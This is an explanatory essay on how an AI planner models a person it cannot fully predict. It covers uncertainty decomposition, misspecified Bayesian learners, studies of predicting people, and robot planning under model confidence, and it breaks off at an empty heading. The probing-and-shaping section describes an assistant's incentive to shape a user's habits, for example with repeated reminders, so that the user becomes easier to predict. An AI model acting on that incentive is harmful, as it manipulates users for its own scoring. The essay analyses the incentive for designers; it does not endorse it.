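# How an AI planner handles a person it cannot predict, and whether it gains by probing or shaping them

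## What it means to model a person as a data-generating process

Many computer systems act on forecasts about people. A bank estimates whether an applicant will repay before it sets an interest rate, and a digital assistant estimates whether its user will go along with a plan before it proposes one. Statisticians treat the person as a data-generating process, meaning whatever produces the observations. They describe this process as a probability distribution over the observations, given the past and the system's own actions. Some of what people do fits none of the descriptions available to the system. The system can treat that behavior as noise, try to learn more about it, or act on the person to reduce it.

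### An assistant with two plans

Suppose an assistant proposes either a bold plan or a safe plan to the same person each day. The bold plan is worth 10 if the person accepts it and 0 if they decline. The safe plan is worth 5 either way. If the person accepts the bold plan with probability $p$, its average value is $10p$, so it is the better choice exactly when $p$ is above one half. On days when the assistant proposes the safe plan, it does not learn whether the person would have accepted the bold one.

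*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes nearly the same choice in a commercial product. A code editor predicts a programmer's next edit and must decide whether to show the prediction. In the paper's simplified version, the reward is 0.75 if the programmer accepts the suggestion, -0.25 if the programmer rejects it, and 0 if the system shows nothing. If $p$ is the probability that the programmer accepts, the average reward for showing a suggestion is $0.75p - 0.25(1-p)$. This is positive when $p$ is above 25%, and that threshold is the only difference from the assistant's choice.

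A predictor is a system trained to state probabilities for outcomes, such as a 60% chance that the person accepts today. A planner chooses actions by their expected or guaranteed results under its model. The assistant needs both, though one trained network can do both jobs. The Cursor system, for example, learns directly when to make a suggestion, and its developers only presume that it represents the chance of acceptance internally. A planner's policy is the rule that maps what it has seen to what it does, such as proposing the bold plan whenever the estimated chance of acceptance is above one half. The hypothesis class is the set of models a learner can consider, such as all models in which the person accepts at some fixed rate.

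Log loss measures how good a predictor's probabilities are. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to what happened, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A forecast of an 80% chance of acceptance has a loss of 0.32 bits if the person accepts and 2.32 bits if they decline, while a 50% forecast has a loss of 1 bit either way. The average loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the process that produces the answers.

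### Why the formal answer is always yes

Write $y_t$ for the person's response on day $t$, $a_t$ for the assistant's action, and $h_{t-1}$ for everything that happened before that day. The probability of a whole run of responses, when the assistant takes the actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$, is then a product with one factor per day:

$$P(y_1, \dots, y_n \,;\, a_1, \dots, a_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid h_{t-1}, a_t)$$

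Suppose the assistant proposes the bold plan three days in a row, and the person accepts twice and then declines. If the model gave these responses probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2, it gave the whole sequence a probability of 0.084, their product. The three daily penalties add up to 3.57 bits, which is also minus the base-2 logarithm of 0.084. A predictor that does well day by day has therefore given high probability to the person's whole record.

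The product does not require the person to be consistent, because each factor may depend on the entire past. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, an early theoretical account of general-purpose agents, defines an agent's environment this way, without assuming that the environment's rules stay the same over time or that only its present state matters. Any sequence of responses fits this form, so anyone can be modelled as a data-generating process in the formal sense. This follows from probability theory and gives almost no information about people. A distribution that assigns probability 1 to each response that occurred fits the record perfectly but may be useless for predicting later ones.

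Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*, reject the idea that a true distribution lies behind human behaviour. They argue that modellers construct probabilities about people by choosing which attributes to record and which population to count. In one of their examples, three people among millions share a very favourable credit profile, and two of the three happen to default. Few lenders would call two thirds the true risk for that profile. To show the effect of the choice of population, Höltgen and Williamson trained models to predict income from US census data, some on 2017 alone and some on 2014 to 2017. For their tuned models, about a tenth of the predictions for 2018 differed by at least 10% between the two versions, although accuracy hardly changed. The assistant has the same problem on a small scale, since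 the person's acceptance rates over the last month and the last year will usually differ.

This seems right as an argument against a single correct probability for each person. It is a much weaker objection to forecasting, because log loss compares a forecast with what happened and needs no true probability. Höltgen and Williamson prove a version of a standard learning guarantee by counting possible draws from a finite population, without referring to a distribution behind them. A data-generating process is best understood as a description relative to a choice of inputs. Calling a person "unmodellable" then means that a given learner can't model them from given inputs, though a better-informed learner might be able to.

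The remaining questions are whether a learner can find a good description of the person from the data it gets, and whether that description still holds once a planner uses it.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) restates a classic positive result about Bayesian learners. Such a learner gives every model in its class some starting weight, then each day shifts weight towards the models that gave the observed response a higher probability. If the true process is in the class with starting weight $w$, the learner's predictions converge to those of the true process. The person can change over time, as long as some model in the class describes how they change. The weighted mixture gives any sequence of responses at least $w$ times the probability that the true process gives it, so the learner's total log loss exceeds that of the true process by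 at most $\log_2(1/w)$ bits, or about 10 bits with a thousand equally weighted models. These guarantees require the learning problem to be realizable, meaning that the true process lies in the hypothesis class, and with a person there is rarely a way to check this.

### Four reasons a response may be unpredictable

Suppose the person accepts the bold plan on 90% of days after a good night's sleep and on 30% of days after a bad one, and half the nights are good. An assistant that cannot tell how the person slept faces an acceptance rate of 60%, however many days it observes. The remaining variation is irreducible noise (also called aleatoric uncertainty), which more data cannot remove unless the learner's inputs change. Here it keeps the assistant's average prediction loss at or above 0.97 bits a day. If the person connects a sleep tracker, that minimum drops to 0.68 bits, and the assistant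 can switch to the safe plan after bad nights, which raises its average payoff from 6 to 7. The survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that what counts as irreducible depends on the inputs, the outcomes and the hypothesis class. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, adds that measuring more features reduces the noise but can increase the uncertainty that comes from limited data. With the tracker, the assistant has to learn two acceptance rates instead of one from the same number of days.

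Limited data is a separate obstacle. After three answers from a new user, two of them acceptances, the assistant cannot rule out a long-run acceptance rate of 40% or one of 90%, and those rates call for different plans. Uncertainty about which model is right is called reducible or epistemic uncertainty, and more data can remove it. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) shows that it matters where the data comes from, using a construction that is easy to adapt to the assistant. Suppose the assistant has proposed the bold plan only on weekdays, when the person's answers are as random as coin tosses. At weekends the person either accepts every bold plan or declines every one, and the assistant initially considers these equally likely. Its uncertainty about Saturday is exactly one bit. A million more weekdays would not reduce that uncertainty, but a single Saturday proposal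 would remove it.

The hypothesis class may also contain no adequate model, which is called misspecification. Suppose a person accepts every second bold plan, and the assistant considers only models with a fixed acceptance rate. Its estimate settles at 50% and its loss at 1 bit a day, as if the person were deciding by coin flip. A model that used the previous answer would predict them perfectly, but an assistant limited to fixed-rate models would find it hard to tell this failure from noise. *Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025), a paper on the limits of uncertainty estimates, makes the same point about standard methods for predicting quantities. When a model systematically misses the true average, its error inflates the estimate of noise, while the estimate of uncertainty from lack of knowledge can stay low.

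Lastly, the person may react to the prediction or to the policy behind it. If the assistant announces "you will probably accept this", a contrary person may decline for that reason. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, review work on performative prediction, meaning prediction that changes the outcome it is about. Their first example is a bank that scores an applicant as risky and therefore charges a high interest rate, which helps cause the default. Old records are a poor guide in such cases because they predate the forecast's effect.

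### Observing a person, acting on them, and being anticipated

Predicting what a person will do when left alone is different from predicting what they will do if the assistant steps in. Suppose a human secretary did the assistant's job before it. The secretary could see how well the person had slept and proposed the bold plan only after a good night's sleep. In the secretary's records, the person accepted the bold plan 90% of the time. An assistant that learns from those records but cannot see how the person slept will expect an average of 9 from the bold plan and get 6. The records are accurate, but they describe what happened when someone who knew more made the choice.

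*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the mistake with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. The model then has to choose without that information, so it picks a box at random. If it treats its own choice as it would treat the expert's, it infers that the prize must be in the box it picked and predicts success with certainty, although the correct probability is one half. To avoid this, the system has to treat its own actions as interventions, which are evidence about what follows from them but not about the hidden facts that came before. The planner therefore needs $P(y \mid \mathrm{do}(a))$, the probability of a response $y$ when the planner itself brings about action $a$, whereas the secretary's records supply $P(y \mid a)$.

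A person is harder to model when they know the planner's policy. Suppose they have worked out that the assistant proposes the bold plan whenever its estimate is above one half. They may decline a few plans they would otherwise have accepted, to push the estimate down and get a quiet week. The product of daily factors conditions on the assistant's actions, which can include showing the person a forecast, but not on its policy, which also covers what the assistant would do in situations that never arise. Given the same history and the same proposal, this person would answer differently under a different policy. They can still formally be modeled as a data-generating process under any fixed policy, but a distribution learned under one policy can't be relied on under another.

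*Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) studies environments that can simulate the agent and respond to what it would have done. A predictor can also have only partial knowledge of the agent's policy. In a test problem from *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), the agent takes a certain option with probability $p$, and a predictor of accuracy $\alpha$ reads the agent's policy and expects that option with probability $p(2\alpha - 1) + (1 - \alpha)$. This probability equals $p$ when $\alpha = 1$, and 0.5 whatever the policy when $\alpha = 0.5$. Someone who has used an assistant for months probably predicts it with an accuracy between these two values.

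Mutual anticipation also makes it harder to choose a hypothesis class. If the person has a model of the assistant and widens it to include the assistant's latest policy, the person may behave differently. That new behaviour may fall outside the assistant's hypothesis class, and widening the class to include it may change the assistant's policy in turn. Meulemans and colleagues describe this loop for pairs of Bayesian agents. Ending the loop requires a class rich enough to contain agents that reason with that same class.

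### Probing and shaping

A planner can act on the person as well as forecast them. Probing means acting on a person to learn how they respond. If the assistant puts the chance of acceptance on a Saturday at 40%, a bold proposal is worth 4 on average, 1 less than the safe plan, but the person's answer may help the assistant plan better for many later Saturdays. Shaping means acting on a person in a way that changes how they respond, here so that they become easier to predict. For example, the assistant might send a reminder every evening until accepting becomes a habit. One act can do both, since a proposal made to learn something may also start a habit.

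Research on causal models has names for the two corresponding incentives. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes the value of information in terms of which variables a decision-maker would benefit from knowing before it decides. An agent has an instrumental control incentive when it can influence a variable and gains through that influence. *Agent Incentives* (2021) shows that an analysis will miss a real control incentive if its causal diagram leaves out the arrow from the variable to the agent's payoff. For example, a designer who forgets that a person's habits affect the assistant's payoff would find no incentive for the assistant to shape those habits.

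When does the assistant earn more by giving up some reward to probe the person than by acting on what it already knows? And when does it score higher because the person has become easier to predict? The second answer depends on how the designer scores the system. If a person comes to decline every bold plan, a predictor judged by log loss can score perfectly, but the planner still earns only 5 a day. An incentive also doesn't determine what a system will do, because training may not find the rewarded behaviour.

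## How much of one person's behaviour can be predicted today

Whether an AI planner gains by probing or shaping a person depends partly on how much of that person's behaviour it fails to predict, which differs greatly between tasks. Models that forecast a teenager's life six years ahead usually do little better than guessing the average. The best simulations of survey respondents match people's answers almost as often as people repeat those answers two weeks later.

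### Life outcomes six years ahead

In 2017, 160 research teams entered the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest to predict six outcomes for families when their child was 15, such as the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The data came from a long-running study of families with a child born in a large US city around 2000. For each family, the teams had nearly 13,000 pieces of information from the child's birth to age nine. The organisers scored the predictions on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen.

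Simple accuracy would have been a poor score here. According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, only 6% of families in the training data had experienced an eviction, so a model that predicted "no eviction" for everyone would be right about 94% of the time. The organisers instead used $R^2$, which compares a model's squared errors with those from predicting the average for everyone:

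$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the outcome for child $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction and $\bar{y}$ is the average in the training data. Perfect prediction scores 1 and guessing the average scores 0. The best entry for school grades scored 0.19, so its typical error was only about 10% smaller than that from guessing the average.

In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) tried to find out why the errors remained. They interviewed 40 of the families, deliberately including many children whose grades were far above or below the best entry's prediction. The model had predicted a grade average of 3.15 for one boy, on a scale from 1 to 4, but he reported 1.75. That term he attended an online school from the basement, where he often played video games, and his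 grades recovered after his mother put a stop to it. No data from before age ten could have included this. One girl had said at age nine that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available. The interviews revealed physical fights and calls to the police. Lundberg and colleagues did not find a short list of extra survey questions that would have greatly improved the predictions.

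We cannot tell from a low score alone whether the behaviour is noisy, the inputs leave out something important, or the model is poor. *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously*, in The Regulatory Review, summarises the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's argument that the problem is a lack of data, because a life has too many interacting causes for anyone to record. Some of the interviews fit this view. But some of the error may have come from having too few families to learn from. The teams could learn from only 2,121 children with known grades, and Lundberg and colleagues point out that even if every feature were a yes-or-no answer, there would be far more possible combinations than people who have ever lived.

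Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, extended the test to 484 outcomes from the same study. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The median $R^2$ was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the chosen models did no better than guessing the average. The median gain from complex methods over a regression with a single feature was only 0.01. Height was one of the most predictable outcomes, with an $R^2$ of 0.62, but a model that used only the child's sex and height at age nine did about as well.

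These results are for standard methods predicting six years ahead, and either the methods or the long horizon could be keeping the scores low. Better data can also improve predictions. Cantrell and colleagues cite work by Sivak and colleagues in which a small survey predicted births and adoptions better than large government registers did, mainly because it asked people whether they intended to have children. An assistant that can ask its user what they plan to do tomorrow has a similar advantage.

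### Choices in laboratory experiments

Predicting a person's next choice in an experiment is easier. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 trained further on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Binz and colleagues held back a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur predicted each of these participants' choices from the text of the experiment and the same person's earlier choices. Its average log loss was 0.63 bits per choice, compared with 0.81 bits for cognitive models designed for particular tasks. This means that Centaur typically gave the choice the person made a probability of about 64%, compared with about 57% for the specialised models.

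A preprint of the same work, *Centaur* (2024), compares the model with a "noise ceiling", an estimate of the best score possible given the randomness in people's choices. The comparison was possible for only two experiments, and Centaur beat the ceiling in both. The estimate treated each choice as unrelated to earlier ones, while Centaur could use patterns in a person's earlier choices. When Centaur had to predict each choice separately, it reached roughly half of the estimated ceiling and did about as well as the specialised models. As with the sleep tracker in the assistant example, how much behaviour looked like irreducible noise depended on the inputs.

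Centaur's critics argue that it relies too heavily on these patterns. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu found that it could beat specialised models without any description of the task, but that on other tasks it did worse than those models without the history of choices. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) replaced the instructions in four experiments with an order to choose the same key every time. A model that followed the order would have predicted people badly, yet Centaur still predicted them better than the specialised models did. Its predictions were better still with the original instructions, so it was making some use of the task description.

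Predicting the next choice well also doesn't guarantee a realistic simulation. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) had Centaur play through whole experiments using its own earlier choices instead of a person's. In one task, the better of two options became the worse one halfway through. People usually switch after several trials, but some runs of Centaur never did. In a second task, people explore more when they have more choices left, but Centaur did not. This conflicts with Binz and colleagues' earlier report of human-like exploration in the same task.

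Two further papers, *Not Even Wrong* (2025) and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), object that matching people's behaviour does not make Centaur a model of human thought. A planner may not need such a model. The reliance on past choices is a bigger problem for the planner. If the person has accepted the bold plan ten days in a row, they will probably accept it again, but those choices don't help predict how they will respond to a kind of plan they have never seen.

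### How consistently people repeat their answers

People do not always give the same answer twice, which limits how well any system can predict them. Suppose the person accepts the bold plan on 80% of days, and nothing the assistant can observe distinguishes those days from the others. The assistant's best strategy is to guess "accept" every day, which is right 80% of the time.

Researchers estimate this limit by asking people the same questions twice, often two weeks apart, and counting how often the answers match. The match rate is not quite the limit itself. Two answers from the person above match with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$, so a retest would give 68% even though the assistant can be right 80% of the time. More generally, suppose someone gives answer $k$ with probability $q_k$, independently each time. Then

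$$\sum_k q_k^2 \;\le\; \max_k q_k \;\le\; \sqrt{\sum_k q_k^2}$$

The sum on the left is the expected match rate, and the middle term is the best possible accuracy. If the match rate is 80%, the best possible accuracy is therefore between 80% and 89%. A predictor's accuracy can exceed the match rate because the predictor can always give the person's usual answer, while the person's first answer may have been unusual.

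Memory has the opposite effect, because people who remember their first answer may repeat it. This raises the match rate without making the first answer easier to predict, so the retest is a useful benchmark but not a strict upper bound.

### Simulations of particular people

A digital twin, in this research, is a language model that uses information about a particular person to answer questions as that person would. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of more than two thousand people's answers to 500 questions for building the twins and 88 more for testing them. Early twins scored 72% on the test questions, which was 88% of the score people themselves got when retested. In a later analysis of the same data, *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026), a language model scored 76%,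 and people's own retest score was 82%. The model also tended to do worse on questions that people answered inconsistently, as one would expect if some of its errors came from variation in people's own answers.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave the twins a harder test. They compared 1,784 people from the same dataset with their twins on 164 outcomes from 19 new studies, such as whether the person would share a particular article. The accuracy score was 1 minus the average error as a fraction of the answer scale, so predicting 6 when the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83. The twins averaged 0.748. A language model with no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. Adding hundreds of personal answers to basic demographic facts did not significantly change accuracy.

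The personal answers were more useful for telling people apart. The average correlation between people's responses and their twins' responses was 0.20, compared with 0.15 for twins that had only demographic facts. A correlation of 0.20 is still weak. Peng and colleagues did not compare these scores with a retest of the new questions, so it is unclear how much room for improvement remained.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) had better results in its November 2026 revision. An AI interviewed 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. The participants also filled in surveys and played economic games for real money, and repeated these measures two weeks later. Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, simulated each person using different parts of this material. Park and colleagues also trained a smaller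 model on other participants' answers to the same questions.

| Basis of the prediction | General Social Survey: answers matched | Personality traits: correlation | Economic games: average error, 0–1 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, or average choice in the games | 59.3% | – | 0.28 |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Interview and surveys | 72.8% | 0.86 | 0.29 |
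| Interview and surveys, with extra training | 75.2% | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.95 | 0.21 |

On the General Social Survey, a standard survey of American attitudes and circumstances, Opus 5.5 reached 92% of the retest score when it had both the interview and the surveys. That ratio overstates how well it predicts individuals, because predicting the most common answer for everyone already reaches 75% of the retest score. Opus 5.5 closed about two thirds of the gap between that baseline and the retest score, and the model with extra training closed almost four fifths.

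The contrast with Peng and colleagues' results probably has several causes. Peng and colleagues mainly used an older model, GPT-4.1, although newer models did not do clearly better in their tests. The questions also differed. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that closely overlapped with the interview, but they estimate that the interviews still contained the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions and gave a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. Peng and colleagues' studies often put people in situations that their earlier answers had not covered.

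The games are closer to the assistant's problem because the participants' choices had consequences for them. The interviews and surveys did not help Opus 5.5 in the games, and its simulated players were more self-interested than the real ones. The extra training reduced the average error, but mostly by making the model predict the same answer for nearly everyone.

None of these studies tested how people respond to a system that acts on them. The participants did not see the predictions, and the models did not choose the questions to influence anyone. A digital twin with accurate information about a person's politics and personality may still be wrong about what they will do after a week of reminders. Persuasion experiments and other studies of people's reactions to AI can test that.

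### Why groups are easier to predict

Suppose 1,000 people each accept the bold plan with probability 60%, independently of one another. The best guess for any one of them is "accept", which will be wrong 40% of the time. The share of the group that accepts is much easier to predict, because the individual surprises mostly cancel out. The share's standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 / 1000}$, or about 1.5 percentage points, so it will fall between 57% and 63% about 95% of the time. The forecaster can predict this without knowing anything more about any particular person.

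*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a model that predicts what share of each group will choose each answer to a survey question. On questions left out of its training, the average discrepancy was 4.5%, meaning that this share of the predicted answers would have to move to other options to match the real ones. Using the national figures for every group gave a discrepancy of 5.6%, so much of the model's accuracy came from groups resembling the country as a whole.

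Averaging several of one person's answers can also help a forecaster. In Cantrell and colleagues' study, the median $R^2$ was 0.06 for measures that combined several survey items, such as an index of material hardship, and 0.02 for other outcomes.

Averaging does not remove errors that all the predictions share. The average answer of Peng and colleagues' twins typically missed the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, which made it roughly as accurate as the average of ten randomly chosen people. Adding more twins would not remove this error, because they all share the same bias. Errors also don't cancel when one event affects everyone. If bad news makes all 1,000 people cautious on the same day, the acceptance rate may fall far below 57%.

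A company that offers the bold plan to all 1,000 people can therefore expect a total value close to 6,000 on an ordinary day, compared with 5,000 from the safe plan, even though it doesn't know who will decline. An assistant with one user can average only over that user's days, and the user may change over that time.

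## What a probabilistic model does with behaviour it cannot explain

Suppose a person accepts the bold plan on 60% of days, and nothing the assistant records distinguishes those days from the rest. A well-trained predictor will forecast a 60% chance of acceptance every day. But a predictor may give the same forecast for a person who follows a simple rule, if none of its models contains that rule. Standard measures of uncertainty often do not distinguish the two cases.

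### How log loss rewards spread-out forecasts

Let $p(y)$ be the probability that the person gives response $y$, relative to the inputs the assistant has, and let $q(y)$ be the forecast. The average log loss splits into two parts:

$$\sum_y p(y)\log_2\frac{1}{q(y)} \;=\; \underbrace{\sum_y p(y)\log_2\frac{1}{p(y)}}_{H(p)} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_y p(y)\log_2\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}}_{D(p\,\|\,q)}$$

The loss splits into these two terms because $1/q$ equals $1/p$ times $p/q$, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. $H(p)$ is the entropy of the person's behaviour, and $D(p\,\|\,q)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the forecast from that behaviour. No forecast can change the entropy, so a predictor can lower its loss only by reducing the divergence, which is zero when the forecast matches the true probabilities and positive otherwise.

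For the person who accepts on 60% of days, the entropy is 0.97 bits, which is also the average loss of a 60% forecast. A forecast of 90% adds a divergence of 0.45 bits, while a forecast of 50% adds only 0.03. A forecast of 100% has an infinite loss as soon as the person declines once. A predictor that finds no pattern therefore does best when its probabilities match how often each response occurs.

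A planner's losses depend instead on which plan it chooses. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) shows that every decision has its own version of this split. The assistant loses 5 whenever it chooses the wrong plan. A declined bold plan earns 0 when the safe plan would have earned 5, and a safe plan earns 5 when the person would have accepted the bold one for 10. At an acceptance rate of 60%, the bold plan is the better choice but is still wrong on 40% of days. The resulting average loss of 2 a day corresponds to the entropy. A forecast of 90% adds no loss, since it leads to the same choice. A forecast of 45% has a much smaller divergence, 0.07 bits, but it makes the assistant choose the safe plan and lose another 1 a day on average.

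### Noise and ignorance

A Bayesian learner's forecast is the weighted average of its models' forecasts. Write $\theta$ for a model and $D$ for the data so far. The entropy of the forecast then splits as follows:

$$\underbrace{H[p(y\mid D)]}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta\mid D}\,H[p(y\mid \theta)]}_{\text{noise}} \;+\; \underbrace{I(y;\theta\mid D)}_{\text{reducible}}$$

*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) credits Depeweg and colleagues with formalising this split in 2018. The noise term is the average uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew which model was right. The mutual information $I$ measures how much the next response would reveal, on average, about which model is right, and is zero when all the models give the same forecast.

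Suppose the assistant has a new user and considers two models equally likely: the user accepts 90% of bold plans, or 30% of them. The forecast is 60% and the total uncertainty is 0.97 bits, of which 0.68 are noise and 0.30 are reducible. The person whose acceptance depended on a night's sleep had the same 60% rate and 0.97 bits of uncertainty, but all of it was noise to an assistant that could not observe sleep. After one acceptance, the forecast for the next day rises to 75% for the new user and stays at 60% for the other person.

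The reducible part is harder to estimate for a neural network. Developers often train several copies from different random starting points and use the disagreement between them as the estimate. Young proves that this disagreement can shrink to zero while the true uncertainty stays the same, and that in other conditions it mostly reflects the random starting points. In one of Young's experiments, the disagreement fell about a thousandfold with no change in the true uncertainty. Bickford Smith and colleagues found that even in very simple problems with exact Bayesian updating, the mutual information after only a few observations was a poor guide to how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove.

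Both terms also depend on which models the learner considers. Jiménez and colleagues call the extra loss of the best model in the class, compared with the true process, "approximation error". The formula has no term for it because it compares the models only with one another. Jiménez and colleagues accept that this error may disappear in large neural networks, which can approximate almost any function, but argue that limited data causes a similar problem, because training then has to favour simpler functions and may smooth over a real pattern. In their test on artificial data, a group of networks missed a rapid but almost noise-free variation, and the errors were classed as noise, while the networks' predictions hardly differed.

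### Becoming certain of a wrong model

The statistician Robert Berk showed in 1966 what happens to a Bayesian learner when no model in its class is right. With enough independent observations, and under fairly general conditions, nearly all the weight goes to the model with the smallest divergence from the truth, however large that divergence is. The reason is visible in the odds between two models $a$ and $b$. Each new response $y$ changes the base-2 logarithm of the odds by $\log_2 \frac{q_a(y)}{q_b(y)}$, and the average change is

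$$\sum_y p(y)\log_2\frac{q_a(y)}{q_b(y)} \;=\; D(p\,\|\,q_b) - D(p\,\|\,q_a)$$

How fast the odds shift depends only on the difference between the two divergences. If model $a$ is closer by 0.1 bits, the odds in its favour double about every ten days, whether the divergences are 0.1 and 0.2 bits or 5.1 and 5.2.

Consider again the person who accepts every second bold plan. The assistant proposes the bold plan daily, and the person accepts on odd days and declines on even days. This time the assistant considers only two models, with fixed acceptance rates of 0.3 and 0.6 and equal starting weights. After 100 days, the person has accepted 50 times and declined 50 times. The odds in favour of 0.6 are

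$$\frac{0.6^{50}\times 0.4^{50}}{0.3^{50}\times 0.7^{50}} \;=\; \left(\frac{0.24}{0.21}\right)^{50} \;\approx\; 794$$

This person's answers are not independent, but the order of answers doesn't affect the calculation for fixed-rate models, so the result is the same as for a person who accepts at random half the time. The divergence from that person is 0.03 bits a day for the rate of 0.6 and 0.13 bits for the rate of 0.3. The difference, just under 0.1 bits a day, adds up to 9.6 bits over 100 days, or 794 to 1 in favour of 0.6.

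The assistant is now 99.9% sure of a rate that is wrong even as an average. Its loss of 1.03 bits a day is slightly worse than that of a constant 50% forecast. More data of the same kind makes it more certain, with odds of about 630,000 to 1 after 200 days. The uncertainty formula attributes 0.97 bits to noise and less than 0.001 bits to reducible uncertainty. The assistant expects an average of 6 from the bold plan and gets 5, but it could average 7.5 by proposing the bold plan on odd days and the safe plan on even days.

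When two wrong models are equally close to the truth, chance determines which one the evidence favours. Suppose the person decides by coin toss, and the assistant considers only acceptance rates of 0.4 and 0.6. Each acceptance multiplies the odds for 0.6 by 1.5 and each refusal divides them by 1.5, so the odds move at random. After 100 days, there is a 37% chance that they favour one rate by more than 50 to 1.

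Bayesian updating only compares the models with one another, so the designer needs a separate check to find out whether any of them is adequate. One check compares the assistant's actual loss with its expected loss. For the alternating person, these are 1.03 and 0.97 bits a day, a gap small enough to be chance after 100 days. If the class included a rate of 0.5, both figures would be exactly 1 bit. Checking the order of the answers works much better, because a person who decides by coin toss would change their answer about 50 times in 100 days, whereas this person changes it every day. But the designer has to think of checking the order, just as they would have to think of including a model that uses it.

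### Treating confidence in the model as an unknown

Robotics researchers developed a partial remedy between 2018 and 2021. The robot keeps its simple model of the person but continually estimates how well that model is working. The starting point is the noisily rational model of human choice, which economists and cognitive scientists had already used for a long time. It assumes that people usually choose actions with a high value to them, but not always:

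$$P(u \mid x;\beta) \;=\; \frac{e^{\beta\, Q(x,u)}}{\sum_{u'} e^{\beta\, Q(x,u')}}$$

Here $x$ is the person's situation, $u$ is an action and $Q(x,u)$ is the value the model assigns to the action. If one of two actions is worth 1 more than the other, the model gives it a probability of 50% when $\beta$ is 0, 73% when $\beta$ is 1 and 95% when $\beta$ is 3. Researchers traditionally call $\beta$ the person's rationality.

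Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, proposed interpreting $\beta$ as the robot's confidence in its own model. In their example, a small drone has to cross a room where someone is walking, and its model assumes that the person is heading straight for a known destination. If the person walks around a coffee spill that the drone can't detect, the detour is sensible but looks irrational under the model. A lower $\beta$ in this case means that the model has become less able to explain what the person does.

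The drone keeps a probability $b(\beta)$ for each of about ten values of $\beta$ and updates these probabilities after each observed movement:

$$b_{t+1}(\beta) \;=\; \frac{P(u_t\mid x_t;\beta)\;b_t(\beta)}{\sum_{\beta'}P(u_t\mid x_t;\beta')\;b_t(\beta')}$$

In a simplified version with two values of $\beta$, 0 and 3, the drone starts with equal weights on both, and each step goes either towards the destination or away from it, with the two options differing in value by 1. A single step away cuts the weight on $\beta = 3$ from 50% to 9%, because the probability of that step under $\beta = 3$ was only 5%. It then takes four steps towards the destination to bring the weight back above 50%. The full method also moves the weights slightly back towards equality between observations, so that old evidence gradually counts for less.

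To forecast where the person will be, the drone applies the choice model one step at a time and averages over the values of $\beta$. The forecast is a narrow band leading to the destination when high values have most of the weight, and it spreads out in all directions when low values do. The planner rejects any point on the drone's route where the probability of a collision exceeds 1%, so a wider forecast usually makes the drone keep a greater distance. The calculation assumes the worst case for the drone's own deviations from its planned route.

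Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three layouts, then simulated a drone flying through the same space. They compared a drone that adapted $\beta$ with two that kept it fixed, one at 0.05 and the other at 10. When people walked straight to the known destination, all three drones did about equally well. When people had to avoid the spill, the adaptive drone generally stayed further from them than the other two did and reached its goal sooner. When people walked to a destination the model did not include, the three drones kept similar distances from them, but the adaptive one reached its goal several seconds sooner.

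Surprisingly, the drone with permanently low confidence came closer to people than the adaptive one did, possibly because a very wide forecast puts little probability on any one spot, so more routes pass the 1% test. It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from adapting, because 0.05 and 10 are extreme values and Fisac and colleagues did not test a fixed value between them. The drone flew past recordings, so nobody could react to it.

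### Wrong hypotheses about what a person wants

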